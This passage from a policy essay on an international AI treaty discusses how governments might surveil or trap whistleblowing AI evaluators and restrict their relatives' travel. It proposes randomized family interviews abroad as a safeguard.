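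An agreement could also give a hostile government new ways to watch its researchers. The 2025 draft would have governments keep in touch with scientists whose work is close to the forbidden research, and let inspectors track the employment of some of them. Scher's catalogue of 28 possible measures includes monitoring software on work computers and sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. He warns that governments could misuse some measures for political repression, though he considers whistleblower programmes one of the less dangerous. But if officials may also lawfully use stings to test researchers' honesty, an evaluator has more reason to suspect that the person offering to carry her warning abroad is an official.

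### Exit bans on relatives

The draft treaty would forbid governments from retaliating against whistleblowers by restricting their relatives' movement. A government could avoid this rule by imposing the restriction before anyone reports anything. Some families of Chinese AI executives reportedly already need approval to travel abroad, and officials could describe such a requirement as ordinary policy unrelated to whistleblowing.

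A promise of asylum for an evaluator's whole family does not help if only one member can cross the border. The evaluator could send her children abroad before she reports, but if officials are watching her, they may guess why. Safe-conduct papers from a foreign government would not persuade a border officer who had orders to stop the family.

One possible answer is based on the equal visits that Baker and colleagues propose. Each year, inspectors could choose a random group from a list of relevant researchers and invite them all, with their partners and children, to interviews in a neutral country. Most would have nothing to report and would go home after a few days. A family that stayed would still attract attention, but its members would already be together and outside their home country. If their government stopped one family from travelling, it would break a rule that applied to everyone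 on the list.

Governments would probably resist this arrangement, since it would give their best AI researchers a regular chance to leave for good. It would also not protect parents, siblings and colleagues who stayed behind. Without such an arrangement, an institute that offers an evaluator refuge should tell her which relatives it can help to leave and warn her that it may be unable to protect the others.
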